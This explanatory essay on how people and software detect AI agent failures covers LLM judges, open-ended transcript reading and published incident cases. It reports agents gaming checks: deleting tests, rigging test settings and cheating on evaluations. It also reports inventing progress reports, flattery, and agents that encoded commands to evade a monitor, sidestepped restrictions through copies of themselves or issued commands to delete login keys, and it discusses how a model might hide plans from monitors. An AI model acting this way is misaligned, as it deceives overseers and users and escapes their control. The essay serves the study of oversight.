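An LLM judge starts afresh with each transcript, so its accuracy doesn't fall over a long day, but it may fall within a long transcript. Kezendirane cites a 2026 study by Sam Martin and Fabien Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless activity. A judge whose sensitivity was measured on short transcripts may therefore miss far more failures in long ones.

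### When mostly wrong alerts are useful

Suicide prediction is a well-studied case in which both clinicians and formulas have had low precision. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) pooled 102 models covering 20 million people, about 107,000 of whom died by suicide. Some of the models were formulas and others were clinicians' judgments. On average, they identified 44% of the people who later died by suicide. In the 36 studies that followed a whole group of patients over time, only 2.8% of those classed as high-risk died by suicide.

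Machine learning didn't clearly predict suicide better than clinical judgment. Corke and colleagues compared methods by their *odds ratio*, the odds of suicide in the high-risk group divided by the odds in the lower-risk group. It was 11.6 for machine learning and 4.7 for clinical judgment, but both estimates were so uncertain that the difference could be due to chance. Researchers had also tested the machine learning models on the same data they used to build them, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it will be on new patients.

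A precision of 2.8% is too low to justify locking up 100 patients to protect three, but it may be enough to justify something much milder, such as regular phone calls. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (Kessler, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for US veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals. Intensive follow-up for all of them would cost too much, so the researchers looked at the 5% with the highest predicted risk. Only 1.2% of this group died by suicide within a year, but the group accounted for between 22% and 32% of all the suicides, depending on the period after discharge. A follow-up programme for one patient in 20 could therefore reach about a quarter of those who would otherwise die, though we can't tell from the model how many of them the programme would save.

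For the discount agent, automatically blocking every flagged run would delay 199 sound fixes a day to stop 40 bad ones, which customers might not accept. Human review at 5 minutes per alert would take about 20 hours a day, or half an hour per deleted test found. Reading runs at random at the same speed would take almost 17 hours per deleted test found.

At one deletion in 10,000 runs, the reviewers would need about 21 hours to find each deleted test among the alerts, compared with more than 800 hours by reading runs at random. Twenty-one hours is still a lot of work to find one deleted test, but it would be well worth it if the detector were looking for agents that erase a customer's database.

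## Who finds a failure nobody has described yet?

The detector in the running example finds deleted tests because somebody specified what a deleted test looks like. Suppose the discount agent now leaves the failing test alone and instead changes a setting so that the test program always reports success. It does this in 50 of its 10,000 daily runs, as often as it used to delete tests.

The detector can't distinguish these runs from sound ones, so it flags them at its false-positive rate of 2%. That produces one alert a day, among about 200 false ones. The reviewer who opens it will look for a deleted test, find none, and probably close the alert.

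An LLM judge is more likely than a fixed rule to find a failure nobody has described yet because it reads the whole transcript, but a rubric still limits what it reports. For example, Kezendirane's Gemini judge usually described the unfamiliar trick but never flagged it.

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) wanted a set of hard but fair tasks for testing agents. They had a Gemini model score 1,311 hard tasks on whether the instructions matched the checks and whether the difficulty was genuine. It passed 307. Human reviewers then rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. They found that all four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark were impossible. The testing software never triggered the events that the scoring program was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. A judge that compares instructions with checks could easily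 miss this.

### Reading without a rubric

People usually look for undescribed failures by reading transcripts without a preset list of failures. They note whatever looks wrong, group the notes, and split or merge the groups as they read more. They stop when new transcripts add no new groups, which social scientists call *saturation*. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss first described the method in 1967.

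Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied agents that do scientific research. They took 100 research problems from published papers and gave each one to eight combinations of a model and its surrounding program. This produced AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 transcripts averaging 92 steps each. Experts read complete runs, including the code, data files and final reports, and wrote down every failure they saw. They identified 45 failure patterns.

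In 82.5% of the runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and reported its conclusion anyway. This was the most common pattern, and a rubric writer might not have thought of it. One agent, for example, claimed that a simple method of forecasting a building's energy use was 22.4% more accurate than a neural network. The network had barely learned anything, and the agent called the comparison "uninterpretable" in its own review, but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. This run would have passed a rubric that checked whether the agent had overlooked a flaw.

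Three experts then labelled 50 of the transcripts independently, revising the definitions after each round. By the fifth round, their agreement had a kappa of 0.85. An LLM judge that could open the agent's files and run its code agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.75. Claude Opus 5, given only the transcript and a single chance to answer, reached 0.53. Much of the difference was in sensitivity, which was 81% for the judge and 64% for Claude Opus 5, because many of these failures only show up when someone compares the report with the files.

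Agreement may be lower on new transcripts, because the experts had used the same 50 transcripts to refine their definitions. Shi and colleagues, who sorted agents' failures into 12 types, report a kappa of 0.66 between two people and 0.51 for their judge.

Software supplied many of the raw observations behind the 45 patterns, while people did their own reading and settled the definitions. Fei and colleagues explain in an appendix that the AI judge first read the transcripts without any list of patterns and reported every defect it could support with evidence. A second pass matched each defect to a pattern or to none. When the same unmatched behaviour kept turning up, the researchers added a pattern for it.

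The judge's instructions asked for 25 to 40 problems in a typical transcript. This quota helps find new patterns, since the judge can't stop at the obvious ones, but it also encourages the judge to find fault with sound work. The 82.5% figure comes from the same notes, so it may be too high.

### How much is still unseen?

A series of transcripts with no new failure types is weak evidence that every type has been found. If the last 50 failed runs revealed nothing new, up to 6% of future failures could still be of an unknown type, by the rule of three.

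The *Good–Turing estimate* makes use of everything the readers have seen so far. Alan Turing devised it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953:

chance that the next case is a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of cases seen

If exactly five failure types appear only once in 200 failed runs, the next failed run has about a 5 in 200, or 2.5%, chance of showing a new type. Each of those five runs would have shown a new type to someone who had read the other 199, while the remaining 195 would not. The next run is in almost the same position as each of the 200. This assumes that the team reads runs at random and gives each one a single type.

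The 2.5% is the combined share of all the unseen types, which could be five types that each make up 0.5% of failures or 50 that each make up 0.05%. An estimate based on only five cases is also rough, and the true share could easily be half or twice as large.

Even so, it gives the team some idea of what more reading would achieve. If a tenth of the discount agent's runs fail, about 25 failures a day are of a type that nobody has described. The readers would need to read about 40 more failed runs to find the next new type. At 27 minutes each, the time the Who&When experts took, that would take about 18 hours.

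The estimate depends on how finely the team divides its failures. Merging two of the five single cases into an existing type would lower it from 2.5% to 1.5%. Huang and colleagues found no more than 11 failures in any of their 536 narrow groups, but when they used a fixed set of broad categories, the largest held 264. Narrow groups leave more failures on their own, which raises the estimate of how much remains unseen, while broad groups lower it.

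An estimate of how much is left to find is meaningless if it uses counts from a fixed list of patterns. The judge that labeled the cases in AutoResearchEval could only choose one of 45 patterns or none of them, so a new type could never appear in the final counts. Only one pattern occurs exactly once among the 12,712 recorded cases, which would suggest that almost nothing is left to find if the judge had been able to record new types. The estimate needs notes from open reading, taken before the list is fixed.

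It also covers only the kind of runs the team has read. When the discount agent tampers with the tests, the tests pass and the agent reports success. A team that reads only failed runs could reach saturation without seeing the tampering.

### Readers change their minds

Reading also changes people's idea of what a failure is. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals judge how well a language model picked out the names of people, places and organisations in 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, while a tool suggested criteria and turned them into automatic checks.

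Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided that only most of the items should be proper nouns. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

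Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Because of it, a rubric written before anyone has read any transcripts will probably be incomplete, and a reader's first labels may follow a standard the reader has since abandoned. A team has to regrade its early transcripts whenever the criteria change. One participant unhelpfully avoided regrading by twice marking an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

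Drift can also lower standards. The two participants relaxed their rule after seeing the model's outputs, and an overseer who sees an agent weaken tests every day might come to regard that as normal. An LLM judge with a fixed rubric doesn't drift like this, but it also won't revise the rubric after reading something surprising.

The study had only nine participants, who spent about an hour on short outputs that are much easier to read than an agent's transcript. Eight of them were pleasantly surprised by how well the software's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. The software was good at writing down the obvious criteria, and people added others after seeing the outputs.

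### Summarise, cluster and name

Software can also search without a rubric, by clustering descriptions of what went wrong in each run. The resulting groups can be specific enough for a developer to act on. Huang and colleagues found one group of agents that transferred a customer to a human and then skipped the remaining steps of the task. Agents in another group should have produced a data file but kept doing research until the run ended. However, these agents worked in test environments that automatically checked the result, so the failed runs were already identified. In ordinary use there is often no such check, and the software needs some other sign that a run went wrong.

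Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI used its customers' moods as that sign. The method has three steps:

1. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for ones in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. The judges consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and quote the evidence.
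3. AI models group these diagnoses and summarise the common themes.

Nobody gives the judges a list of failures to look for. In one conversation they found, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and then invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted whole rows without warning. In a third, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same follow-up question, which is a fault only because of the repetition.

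Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. A reviewer who reads only those conversations will find violations about twice as fast, but may still miss most of them. Suppose the mood gets worse in 10% of conversations, and violations occur in 2% of these and 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, 20 with violations would be among those the reviewer reads and 90 would be among the rest.

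Users often don't visibly react to a failure. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Of those labelled as failures, 79% contained no overt sign that the user had noticed a problem, 12% contained a clear one, and the rest were mixed. In 63% of all conversations the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to complain, but even in longer conversations half of the failures drew no overt reaction. Sheahan's judges also look for subtle changes in tone, so they may catch more than these figures suggest.

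Potts and Sudhof sorted the failures without overt reactions into seven types and an eighth category for anything unexplained. Claude used the eighth for only 10 conversations. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the list misses few types of failure, because Claude assigned the labels from a summary of 63 predefined signals, such as the user expressing frustration, without seeing the conversation itself. A failure that produced none of those signals would probably have been counted as a success.

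Sheahan also checked the groups of diagnoses against what people already knew. The groups reproduced differences between OpenAI's models that users had discussed on social media. For example, users had complained that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. This makes the method more credible, but it isn't evidence that the method finds problems before people do.

More capable judges did better. On a test labelled by human experts, GPT-5 had the best balance of precision and sensitivity, followed by o3 and o1. GPT-5's severity ratings were also closest to the experts'. The test combined real conversations with ones that human testers wrote to provoke bad behaviour, and problems were more common in it than in normal use. The judges' precision on ordinary conversations would therefore be lower, though the ranking of the three models probably still holds.

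The software read millions of conversations, diagnosed the problems and grouped them, which no team could have done by hand. But users' reactions provided the first clue. According to Sheahan, the judges also found some faults that users seemed not to have noticed. However, these were in conversations where something had already upset the user.

### People read first, then software counts

Before AISI built any detectors for its 6,390 transcripts of hacking exercises, it had people read a sample of failed runs from ten of the 71 tasks. They noticed that some models refused to take part, sometimes by typing the refusal into the tool for submitting answers. Others tried and then gave up, declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help.

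Software then measured what the readers had noticed. One model had called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. About 30% of its transcripts contained the same apology for not helping, and in the longest ones 95% of its messages were some version of that apology. Because the model hadn't tried nearly a third of the tasks, AISI couldn't tell whether it was able to solve them.

To find models that gave up, AISI had GPT-4.1 check each message for statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". In unsolved tasks, three of the models made such statements in 20% to 60% of their messages. Running a check like this on 90 long transcripts cost about £30, so running it on all 6,390 could have cost about £2,000.

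People noticed the refusals first, but an analyst could have found them first from a plot of transcript lengths, where about 30% of that model's transcripts clustered at around 800 messages. The cluster would have looked odd, and opening one of its transcripts would have explained it.

The method can easily miss a new failure that wasn't in the readers' sample, since the later checks mostly followed up on what the readers had noticed. AISI acknowledges that it had no fixed procedure for the reading and only spot-checked the results of the AI scans. The readers also chose failed runs, so they had little chance of finding agents that had succeeded by cheating.

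### Describing the right answer

CAISI was looking for those agents, and it had a way to search for cheating nobody had described. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its early LLM judges were deliberately "overzealous". CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task and asked them to flag any success that differed from it and any use of internet search. People read the flagged runs, decided which were cheating, and wrote the rubric from what they found.

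Such a judge needs a description of how an honest agent would succeed, but not of how an agent might cheat. But it raises many false alarms, because agents often find legitimate solutions that the task's designer didn't think of.

Two of the discoveries came from hacking tests. In one test, agents had to solve puzzles from old hacking competitions, and CAISI found that GPT-5 had looked up published solutions in three runs and o3 in one. In the other, agents had to attack a server through one specific security flaw. Several models instead knocked the server offline by cruder means, which the scoring system accepted. GPT-4o, for example, sent the server an endless stream of random data. In CAISI's overview of the findings, Hamin and Edelman estimate that at least 4.8% of runs on the second test succeeded by cheating, compared with 0.3% on the first.

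CAISI doesn't seem to have anticipated either trick. Its instructions didn't prohibit agents from looking up solutions to the puzzles, or require them to use the specified flaw to bring down the server. It has since added both rules.

CAISI's *Background* credits several earlier discoveries to other evaluators and users. Scale AI, a company that tests models, had caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Users of SWE-bench Verified had discovered that agents could find the fix for a bug in the project's stored history. When CAISI searched its transcripts for agents doing this, it found a model looking at later versions of the code, but never at the fix itself.

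CAISI's software searched the runs, and people confirmed every successful case of cheating. CAISI doesn't report which cases came from the rubric's "other" category, so we can't tell from its results how often an LLM judge recognises a new kind of cheating without help. People also improved the rubric by studying runs where the three judges disagreed, since disagreement often meant a rule was unclear.

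### Which new failures favour people, and which favour software?

None of these studies timed people and software on the same unread transcripts, so we have to infer the answer from how each method works.

Software should have the advantage when the new failure departs from something a team can specify or count, such as the intended solution or the usual length of a transcript. A program can also compare how often two versions of a model use each word, without anyone choosing the words in advance. This suits quirks that seem harmless in a single conversation, such as a chatbot that keeps mentioning goblins. Software also has the advantage when a failure is so rare that readers are unlikely to see it, as long as it leaves a trace the software can detect.

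People should have the advantage when it is hard to tell whether something is a failure. Every step in the transcript may look normal, and the reader has to know what the customer wanted or recognise one unusual fact that changes the judgement, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. People can also look beyond the transcript, as the reviewers did when they found that the GAIA2 tasks were impossible. In such cases a single transcript may be enough, and a larger sample would add little.

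Failures that look like successes are hard for both people and automated detectors to find. When the discount agent makes the test program report success whether or not the code works, no test fails and no customer complains at first. As with deleted tests, the team's readers would need nearly 13 days to be reasonably sure of seeing the trick three times. A rule that flags every change outside the discount code could flag all 50 cases on the first day, along with many legitimate changes. But a person or a capable LLM judge would still have to open one of those alerts and realise what the new setting does.

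## Who noticed first in documented AI failures?

AI companies sometimes publish accounts of how they discovered their own failures. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented in enough detail to ask who noticed first.

Two of the cases, GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins in OpenAI's models, mainly concern a chat assistant, which answers messages and doesn't carry out long tasks. A set of faults in Anthropic's servers affected both its chat assistant and its coding agent. The decline of Claude Code and OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents concern agents.

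### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

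Before the release, some of the experienced testers who talk to each new OpenAI model said that this one "felt" slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test that tracked how a small number of users reacted to the new model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the good results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

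The testers noticed a change, but none of them explicitly identified it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. A vague feeling is hard to act on because nobody knows what to test. It would also help to know how often testers have felt the same way about an update that turned out to be fine, but OpenAI doesn't report this and could hardly have a reliable figure from only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

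The A/B test probably failed because it measured almost the same thing that training rewarded. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test also looked at those ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they used the model. A model that has learned to get a thumbs-up through flattery will do well on a test that counts those ratings, so adding more users to the test wouldn't have helped.

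People were therefore on both sides of this disagreement. Users in the A/B test liked the model, while some testers had doubts. The testers knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, but a user who gets a few flattering answers has no particular reason to object.

### Claude's serving bugs

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that three separate faults were responsible. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted the output, and the third came from the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips. Each had different symptoms and affected different users.

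Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, reports that the earliest fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September. It affected few requests at first but grew worse from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Users were complaining by early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Some of the earliest complaints may have been unrelated to the fault, since so few requests were going wrong then.

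Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025). Privacy controls also made it hard for engineers to read the bad conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. This left Anthropic unusually dependent on users who complained in detail.

### Claude Code's decline

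Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In March and April 2026 many of its users complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default *effort*, a setting that controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium. Some users had complained of long waits. It reversed the change on 7 April.
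- On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to make it quicker to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but because of a bug it did so again at every later turn. The agent carried on working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between actions. It withdrew this instruction on 20 April.

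The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic began investigating them in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems.

Automated tests had detected the effect of lower effort before the release. In Anthropic's evaluations, the model did slightly worse at medium effort but responded much faster, and the company decided that this was a good trade. Many users disagreed, though most kept the medium setting even after Anthropic made it easier to see and change, so those who complained may have had the hardest tasks. Their complaints persuaded Anthropic that it had misjudged how much the drop in performance mattered.

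The reasoning bug is a better example of people noticing a problem that tests missed. The faulty change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices, but couldn't have known that the program was deleting the model's reasoning. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and the engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

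Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 didn't. This suggests that an automated reviewer could have caught the bug before it affected anyone. However, Anthropic already knew which change to examine, and it doesn't say how many sound changes Opus 4.7 would have flagged. It also didn't release Opus 4.7 until 16 April, three weeks after the bug.

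Automated detection did best with the 25-word limit, an instruction Anthropic had given its model. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the limit, and Anthropic investigated only because users had been complaining for weeks. It removed lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of them showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

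Detecting a 3% drop takes many test tasks. Marginlab, an independent group, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day to look for such declines. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the score has to change by about 13.8% to be statistically significant on one day's tasks, and by about 2.3% on the 1,400 tasks run over 28 days. The word limit lasted four days, so Marginlab's tracker could have detected a drop of roughly 7%, but not one of 3%.

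### Counting what users had felt

The most detailed complaint, issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page, came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD. VentureBeat reports that Laurenzo filed it on 2 April with an analysis of 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 actions. The data seem to have come from someone else, because *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the same analysis and a note saying that Claude produced it from benvanik's own data.

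In that note, benvanik describes January as normal, February as starting to slide and March as a complete loss. The analysis looked for signs of this decline in the logs, and found many:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 actions | 8.2 | 21.0 |
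| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 5.9 |

A user could interrupt an agent more often simply because the user has become less patient. Impatience is less able to explain why the agent reads fewer files before editing, since that is the agent's own behavior. The analysis therefore made a vague complaint much more precise, and anyone with old logs could check for the same change.

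Another of its figures comes from a script the user wrote to stop the agent from giving up early or asking needlessly for permission. The script went off 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. Each phrase in it came from a specific incident in which the agent had tried to stop too soon. The zero before 8 March means very little unless the script was already running then or someone searched the older logs for the same phrases, and it is unclear whether either happened.

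The analysis also proposed a cause for the decline, which it argued coincided with a change in early March, when Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning from users. It estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the length of a code stored with each passage. Where both were visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the typical passage had shrunk by 67% by late February, and hiding the reasoning then kept users from seeing that it had become shorter.

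Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed this diagnosis. In a reply also posted on the forum Hacker News under the name bcherny, Cherny explained that the model still reasoned as before after the change, but its reasoning no longer appeared in the logs on users' computers, which could mislead anyone analysing them. Cherny thought two other changes were more relevant. On 9 February the model had begun deciding how long to reason, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort.

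Cherny's point about the logs doesn't explain the counts of reads, edits and interruptions, which don't depend on whether the reasoning is visible. It also doesn't explain the 67% drop, because the late-February estimate comes from a time when the reasoning was still in the logs. Cherny's February change better explains the drop, and it implies that the model really was reasoning less.

The weekly figures are also evidence against blaming the hidden reasoning. The agent read 21.8 files per edit in the last days of January, 6.3 in the following week and 2.8 by the middle of February. Most of the fall therefore happened before Claude Code began hiding reasoning, and before 4 March, the date of the earliest of Anthropic's three changes. The change of 9 February fits better, although the number had started to fall before that too.

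The user's way of working had changed as well. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. By early March, the user was running five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. Some kinds of work need more reading than others, and the analysis didn't compare the same task before and after. The analysis is therefore good evidence that the agent was behaving differently for this user, but poor evidence of the cause.

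Cherny's explanation was incomplete too, because it left out the reasoning bug, which had been active for about 11 days when Cherny replied around 6 April. The complaint, the counts and the company's first explanation all came before anyone had publicly identified the bug, which was making the agent forgetful. Anthropic restored the higher effort setting a day or so after Cherny's reply.

### Complaints without a known fault

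Users were right that something was wrong, but their complaints didn't always coincide with a known fault. Anthropic fixed the reasoning bug on 10 April and introduced the word limit on 16 April, so between those dates none of the three changes affected anyone with an up-to-date copy. Complaints spread further during that time, and screenshots of Laurenzo's went viral on 11 April.

On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. It presented this as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. But the software researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out, in a reply that VentureBeat describes, that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the tasks in both tests, the score had fallen by only about two points, which could easily be chance. The automated test had raised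 a false alarm, which circulated widely among users who already suspected a decline.

Other outside measurements didn't settle the matter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, another security company, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The two results are compatible, because TrustedSec tracked its own team's work and Veracode compared different models, but they would have given an outsider very different ideas of how bad the problem was.

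Some users were still unhappy after Anthropic had dealt with all three changes. One told the company that Claude Code had been "barely usable" for the past couple of days, according to Nolan. That user may have had an old copy of the program, or run into a fault that nobody had identified. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions a psychological explanation. People notice a tool's flaws more once they get used to what seemed magical at first, so an agent that hasn't changed can seem to be getting worse.

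Users complained during each known fault, which looks like high sensitivity, but they also complained when no known fault was active, so it is hard to measure how good they are at noticing failures. If some users always think the product is declining, their complaints will coincide with every real decline, whether or not they have noticed it. A company learns more from a sudden rise in complaints, or from an example its engineers can reproduce. Anthropic thanked the users who had sent feedback from within the program or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

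### The goblins

In late 2025 OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly saw the pattern in November, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%.

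The researcher had the hunch, and software then tested it across far more conversations than anyone could read. An overseer who saw only one of those conversations would have had no reason to report it, since a single mention of a goblin is harmless and may even be charming. Noticing the pattern took someone who had seen several mentions and remembered them. Comparing the frequency of every word could have found the pattern without a hunch, but people would still have had to pick out "goblin" from all the words whose use had changed for harmless reasons.

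OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed at this stage. A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many goblins, which is still few if there were very few before. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, both OpenAI and its users noticed a much larger increase, and the company looked for the cause.

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the choices was "Nerdy". It accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. This difference led OpenAI to investigate that personality.

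OpenAI's models learn partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to help compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

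That didn't explain why goblins also appeared in answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the personality. Rewarding one style had apparently changed the model's behaviour more generally. The model's answers can also be reused in later stages of training, which could reinforce the habit, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5.

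A software search of this material found creatures beyond the two the researcher had named, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs were also suspected, but most mentions of them turned out to be legitimate. Counting the word "frog" would have been a poor way to detect the problem, because many people ask about frogs.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When employees tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, a coding agent, they immediately noticed the goblins again, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

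About four months passed between the first count and the first fix. A better detector in November might not have saved that time, because OpenAI already knew that mentions of goblins were increasing. It had no strong reason to find out why until they became hard to ignore. Software then made the search for the cause much easier, but people had already noticed the habit, chosen the words to look for and decided it was worth investigating.

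### OpenAI's monitor for its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. An LLM judge based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's most powerful model at the time, read the whole transcript, including the agent's reasoning. The system covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

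The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, as well as behaviour they hadn't reported. OpenAI's examples of misbehaviour include agents that encoded their commands to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not found any agent deliberately sabotaging work or scheming against the company.

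In one case, an agent was asked "What is the time?" hundreds of times, probably by an automated script. It began to answer with commands that seemed intended to hijack whatever was asking, including one to delete the user's login keys. If a script was asking, there may have been no person reading the answers, so an employee could easily have missed them. A monitor that reads everything had a good chance of finding them.

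Of the five cases, this is the best evidence that software notices failures first, but it compares which incidents people and the monitor caught, not when they caught them. The monitor could have flagged every incident that employees reported and still have flagged some of them later than employees did.

One commenter objected that employee reports are a weak test of a monitor. Employees see only some of what their agents do, and they are most likely to report conspicuous incidents. A monitor could catch all of those and still miss an agent that was trying to avoid detection. Even for conspicuous incidents, if employees had reported 30 and the monitor had flagged them all, it could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones, by the rule of three.

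A researcher who works on the monitor replied that an agent would first have to work out how to evade it. OpenAI's models seemed unable to control what they wrote in their reasoning, so the monitor should detect an agent planning this. The argument is reasonable for models whose reasoning is easy to read, but it would fail for a model that had learned to hide its plans. The researcher agreed that testing the monitor against deliberate attempts to fool it was a high priority.

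Another commenter wondered whether a model can be trusted to report misbehaviour by a copy of itself. OpenAI answered that it checks each transcript several times with different models, including older ones. That helps if the models have different weaknesses, but Shen and colleagues' two GPT-6 judges shared most of theirs.

The monitor also had a narrower task than the users of Claude Code, because it checked for signs of misconduct, such as getting around a restriction. An agent that edits a file without reading it is careless but isn't breaking any rule, so a misconduct monitor might reasonably ignore it.

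### What companies publish

People seem to have done better than automated tests in most of these cases, but that could be because of which cases companies write about. A company has to explain a fault that gets past the tests and angers thousands of customers, whereas it usually has nothing to announce when a test catches a fault before release and the developers fix it.

The share of postmortems in which people noticed a fault first doesn't measure how good a company's tests are. Suppose a company introduces 100 faults in a year, its tests catch 95, and users discover the other five. If the company publishes a postmortem for each fault that users discovered, people noticed first in all five. If the tests had caught only 50 faults, the company would have published 50 postmortems, and people would still have noticed first in every one.

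Faults that a company fixes quickly may leave little public trace. Anthropic introduced a fault in Claude Code on January 26, 2026, and withdrew it on January 28. An engineer mentioned this online in a few lines but did not explain how the company had found it.

The same selection hides some successes by people. If OpenAI's testers dislike a model and the company fixes it before release, the public doesn't hear about it. Failures that neither people nor software notice don't appear in any account. OpenAI's description of its monitor probably has the opposite bias from a postmortem, because a company presenting a new safety system has reason to choose examples where it works.

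Hindsight also makes people seem to have noticed faults earlier than they did. Claude and ChatGPT have so many users that somebody is probably always complaining that the product has got worse. Once a company has confirmed a fault, it is easy to find an earlier complaint and call it the first human notice, even if that user was annoyed about something else. Companies are less likely to search their old test results for a day when a score dipped slightly.

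The cases are therefore better evidence of how tests can fail than of how often they fail. To compare people and software fairly, a company would have to record every fault, including those caught before release, and who or what found it. It would also have to count false alarms from both.

### The dates

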